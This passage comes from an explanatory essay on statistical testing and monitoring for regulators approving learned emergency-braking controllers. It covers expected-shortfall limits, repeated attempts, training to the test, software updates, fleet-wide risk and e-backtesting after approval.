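The test puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A regulator could reverse that burden by approving the controller unless the runs showed, with 95% confidence, that ES was above the limit. It would then reject a controller only if 2,400 runs produced at least seven of the worst collisions. The controller with an ES of 0.4 would pass 61% of the time instead of 0.25%. With only 100 runs, it would pass 97% of the time, so a manufacturer would benefit from testing less. The Basel backtest has a similar weakness, since it often passes models that understate risk.

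### Repeated attempts

A manufacturer that fails the test can try again. If a controller that should fail has a 5% chance of passing, ten independent attempts give it about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The regulator should therefore register each attempt before it starts and count the failures. It doesn't need to restrict private rehearsals, as long as the official runs use new scenarios and the software does not change during the test.

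A regulator can divide a 5% allowance for false passes among registered attempts, giving 2.5% to the first, 1.25% to the second and half the previous share to each later one. Passing on the first attempt then takes about 2,950 collision-free runs, and each further attempt takes about 555 more than the one before. The controller that has one collision in 10,000 runs would have a 92% chance of passing within two attempts. A manufacturer's chance of getting an unsafe controller passed would stay below 5%, however many times it tried.

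### Training to the test

Developers can also tune a system to the test. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, uses two diesel emissions scandals as its main examples. In the 1990s, makers of truck engines programmed them to meet American limits at the speeds and loads used in the official test. On long drives the engines switched to another mode and emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later did much the same for nearly seven years. Its cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted more than 40 times the limit on the road.

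This can happen with a learned controller even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat. If the training data include the test scenarios, the controller may handle those well and others badly. Suppose half of the 2,400 runs come from a public catalogue that the developer used for training. Then only the other 1,200 provide evidence about new emergencies, and they support an ES bound of 0.4 instead of 0.3.

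The regulator can prevent this by drawing secret scenarios from the operating domain for each test. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that a team separate from the developers verify the system, using data it has collected itself. Drawing new scenarios is cheap in simulation but expensive on a test track, so a regulator may want to reuse them. If it tells a failed developer only the result, ten attempts on the same scenarios give at most a 50% chance of a false pass, and the regulator can still lower that limit by dividing the allowed chance of a false pass among the attempts. If it also reveals which runs failed, the developer can fix those specific failures, and a later pass on the same scenarios is weak evidence that the system is safe. Developers need to know how their cars crash, so the regulator should disclose the failed runs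 and then stop using that set of scenarios.

Secrecy would not stop software from detecting a simulator or a test track, as the diesel engines in effect detected the laboratory. To catch this, the regulator has to compare the car's behaviour in the test with its behaviour on public roads.

### Updates and changes in use

A regulator cannot avoid the problem of updates by forbidding them. The National Academies point out that a machine in an open environment will encounter unfamiliar objects, such as a new type of vehicle, and that its makers must then collect data and retrain it.

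Showing that a software update makes no difference takes about as many runs as testing the new version from scratch, so the regulator may as well require the full test. Suppose a manufacturer replays 2,400 emergencies with the old and new software and every result is identical. The update could still change the outcome of one emergency in 800, and if each of those became the worst possible collision, ES would rise by as much as 0.125. Evidence about unchanged parts, such as the brakes, would remain valid, as under Srivastava's rule.

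The evidence can also go out of date if the conditions of use change, even if the software does not. The controller with one collision in 10,000 runs would still meet the limit if collisions became 12 times as common. At 13 times, it would fail if all the collisions were of the worst kind. A controller that only just met the limit would have no such margin. If the regulator knows how often each condition now occurs, it can reweight the old results, as in importance sampling, but only for conditions that the test included.

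Some of these changes are impossible to foresee. The National Academies note that developers use examples they already have to test whether a machine can detect unfamiliar objects, and they cannot check before release whether those examples represent what the machine will encounter. A car may also rely on fallible cameras to detect whether it is still within its operating domain.

### From one trip to a whole fleet

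Tests of single trips do not reveal faults that cars share, but a limit on the ES of each trip also limits the ES of the fleet, because ES is subadditive. Suppose 1,000 cars each make one trip a day, and each trip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm of 1. At τ = 0.01, ES is 0.1 per trip, so the fleet's daily ES cannot exceed 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. It gets closer to 100 as more of the failures come from a fault that affects every car at once.

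| Share of failures from a fault that affects every car | ES per trip | Daily ES of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 14 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 53 |
| All | 0.1 | 100 |

Suppose the regulator wants the fleet's daily ES to be at most 30. Without evidence about shared faults, it has to assume the worst and divide the limit by the number of cars, which gives 0.03 per trip. Meeting that limit takes about 10,000 trips without harm. This is a modest test, but a fleet whose cars fail independently would probably not pass it, even though its daily ES is only 4.4.

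The manufacturer could instead simulate whole days, with all the cars facing the same weather, road closures and software faults. If no simulated day had more than five failures, the manufacturer would need about 12,000 days, or 12 million trips, and a credible model of what the cars have in common. A third option is to limit the fleet's size. With an ES of 0.1 per trip, 300 cars could not exceed the fleet limit no matter how their failures were related, and the regulator could allow more cars as evidence accumulated.

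Adding up losses this way makes sense only if they measure harm. On the braking scale, ten near misses with a loss of 0.1 each are not as bad as one collision with a loss of 1, even though the totals are equal.

### Monitoring after approval

Once the cars are on the road, the regulator can keep checking whether the limit holds. The stated error rate of an ordinary statistical test applies to one planned look at the data. If the regulator applies a standard 5% test ten times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it grows with further looks.

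*E-backtesting* (Wang, Wang and Ziegel, 2025) avoids this problem by testing banks' ES forecasts with a series of imaginary bets. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the claim that the forecasts are high enough, at odds that give no gain on average if the claim is true. The payoff for each unit staked is called an e-value. The gambler's capital, known as a test martingale (or supermartingale, if the bets may lose on average), measures the evidence against the claim. If the claim is true, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A regulator who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often anyone checks.

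The braking controller's approval rests on showing that its loss exceeds 0.2 by no more than 0.001 on average. The e-value for each emergency on the road is therefore

e = max(X − 0.2, 0) / 0.001

The bet returns nothing after a successful stop and 800 times the stake after the worst collision. These figures come from Wang and colleagues' formula, with 0.2 in place of the bank's value-at-risk (VaR) forecast and 0.3 in place of its ES forecast. If the gambler stakes 0.375% of the capital each time, every successful stop reduces the capital by 0.375% and every worst-case collision multiplies it by about four. Three such collisions in the first 310 emergencies would raise the alarm. If these collisions rose to one in 200 emergencies, four times the permitted rate, the alarm would come after roughly 1,000 emergencies on average.

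An alarm means that the condition behind the approval no longer holds. It does not prove that ES is above the limit of 0.3, because a different pass mark might still give a bound within that limit. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) describes a test for banks that needs no VaR forecast but accumulates evidence more slowly.

Ruodu Wang describes a test of the method on daily returns of the NASDAQ share index from 2005 to 2021. The method rejected forecasts based on a normal distribution within months of the 2007–2008 crisis. It took longer to reject forecasts that allowed for heavier tails, and it never rejected a forecast deliberately set 10% above one of these.

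### When a good record hides a change

A long good record can delay the alarm. After 10,000 successful stops at a fixed stake, the gambler's capital would be so small that it would take about 30 of the worst collisions in quick succession to raise it to 20. Wang and colleagues point out that a bank could exploit this by overstating its risk for a while and then understating it. A safe first year could also delay the alarm if an update then made a car more dangerous.

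*On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) tested one remedy, setting each stake using only the last 50 days of data. In the simulation, a bank assumed constant volatility while the true volatility rose and fell over 500 days, so it understated its risk only part of the time. Within 1,000 days, the capital reached 20 in 19% of simulations when the stakes used the last 50 days, compared with 3% when they used the whole history. Even the 50-day version usually missed the problem, so a regulator should not expect the test to quickly detect a danger that comes and goes, such as icy roads.

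The regulator can also start a new bet after every update, or every month. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, start a new bet for each period of operation and show how to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among periods. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) notes that the same bets can be turned into a detector for a change at an unknown time. Such a detector typically limits how often false alarms occur, rather than the chance of ever having one.

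The regulator may multiply the results of successive bets, but not those of cars operating at the same time, because one fault could affect them all. It can instead average each day's e-values, which is valid however the failures are related but slows detection. For example, on a day with 1,000 emergencies, a single worst-case collision gives an average e-value of 0.8, which is no evidence of a breach.

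### Graded responses

The regulator can act before the capital reaches 20. Wang suggests green, yellow, orange and red zones, similar to those in the bank rule, with a stronger response at each level. For the braking controller, with one emergency at a time and only the worst kind of collision, the levels could be as follows.

| Capital | Highest chance of a false alarm | Collisions that would reach it | Possible response |
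|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 in the first 185 emergencies | The manufacturer investigates and reports the cause |
| 5 | 20% | 2 in the first 310 | No new cars, and no use in the conditions where the collisions happened |
| 20 | 5% | 3 in the first 310 | The whole fleet switches to the fallback |

The fallback should be an earlier approved version if there is one, because switching off an emergency brake altogether would bring back the collisions it had been preventing. A regulator should investigate any severe crash at once, whatever the capital is, because one crash can reveal a fault that a statistical test would take months to confirm.

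A car can also run a monitor on board. Cao and colleagues monitor a barrier certificate, a learned measure of danger that should not rise on average while the machine operates safely. An alarm triggers an intervention chosen in advance. In tests of a robot controlled by a learned model, this method reduced the number of unsafe runs and added only 0.43 milliseconds to each step. But the monitor checks whether the certificate still fits the data. It does not predict accidents, so a machine can move towards danger without triggering an alarm.

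### A failure-rate limit or required design measures

In its simplest form, the braking test only counts collisions, so the regulator could have written the rule as a limit of one collision in 800 emergencies. He, Fan and colleagues propose a limit of this kind for robots and vehicles, which regulators would tighten in steps as systems improved. Their example is one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. A failure rate is easier to explain to the public, and the regulator does not have to decide how much worse one collision is than another.

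However, a single failure rate ignores severity. A controller with 20 collisions in 10,000 runs, all with losses below 0.4, would clearly fail a limit of one in 800. But if the regulator bounds the rates of light and severe collisions separately and combines the two bounds, the ES bound is 0.28, so the controller meets the ES limit. The ES limit also becomes stricter when more harm is possible. If the worst possible collision had a loss of 10 instead of 1, the permitted collision rate would fall from one in 800 to one in 9,800. A regulator could get much of this benefit by setting two or three failure-rate limits for different severities, as in aviation.

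Another alternative is to require design measures, such as an independent emergency stop or a documented development process. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a process in six stages, from defining the component's role in the machine to checking it after installation. At each stage, developers collect evidence for a safety case. Collecting this evidence can expose a problem that 2,400 runs would miss, such as training data with no pedestrians in wheelchairs.

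Critics say design rules prevent manufacturers from finding better solutions. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that well-written performance standards are often more effective and efficient because firms can choose how to meet them. Coglianese and Nash reply that such standards are only as good as the tests behind them. But a manufacturer can follow every design rule and still produce a controller that crashes too often.

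A regulator can choose its method based on how rare the failure is. It can use a simulator to test within days for a rate of one collision in 800 emergencies. No practical test would be long enough for a rate of one in a billion, so the regulator could instead require an independent safeguard and test how often that safeguard works when the controller fails.
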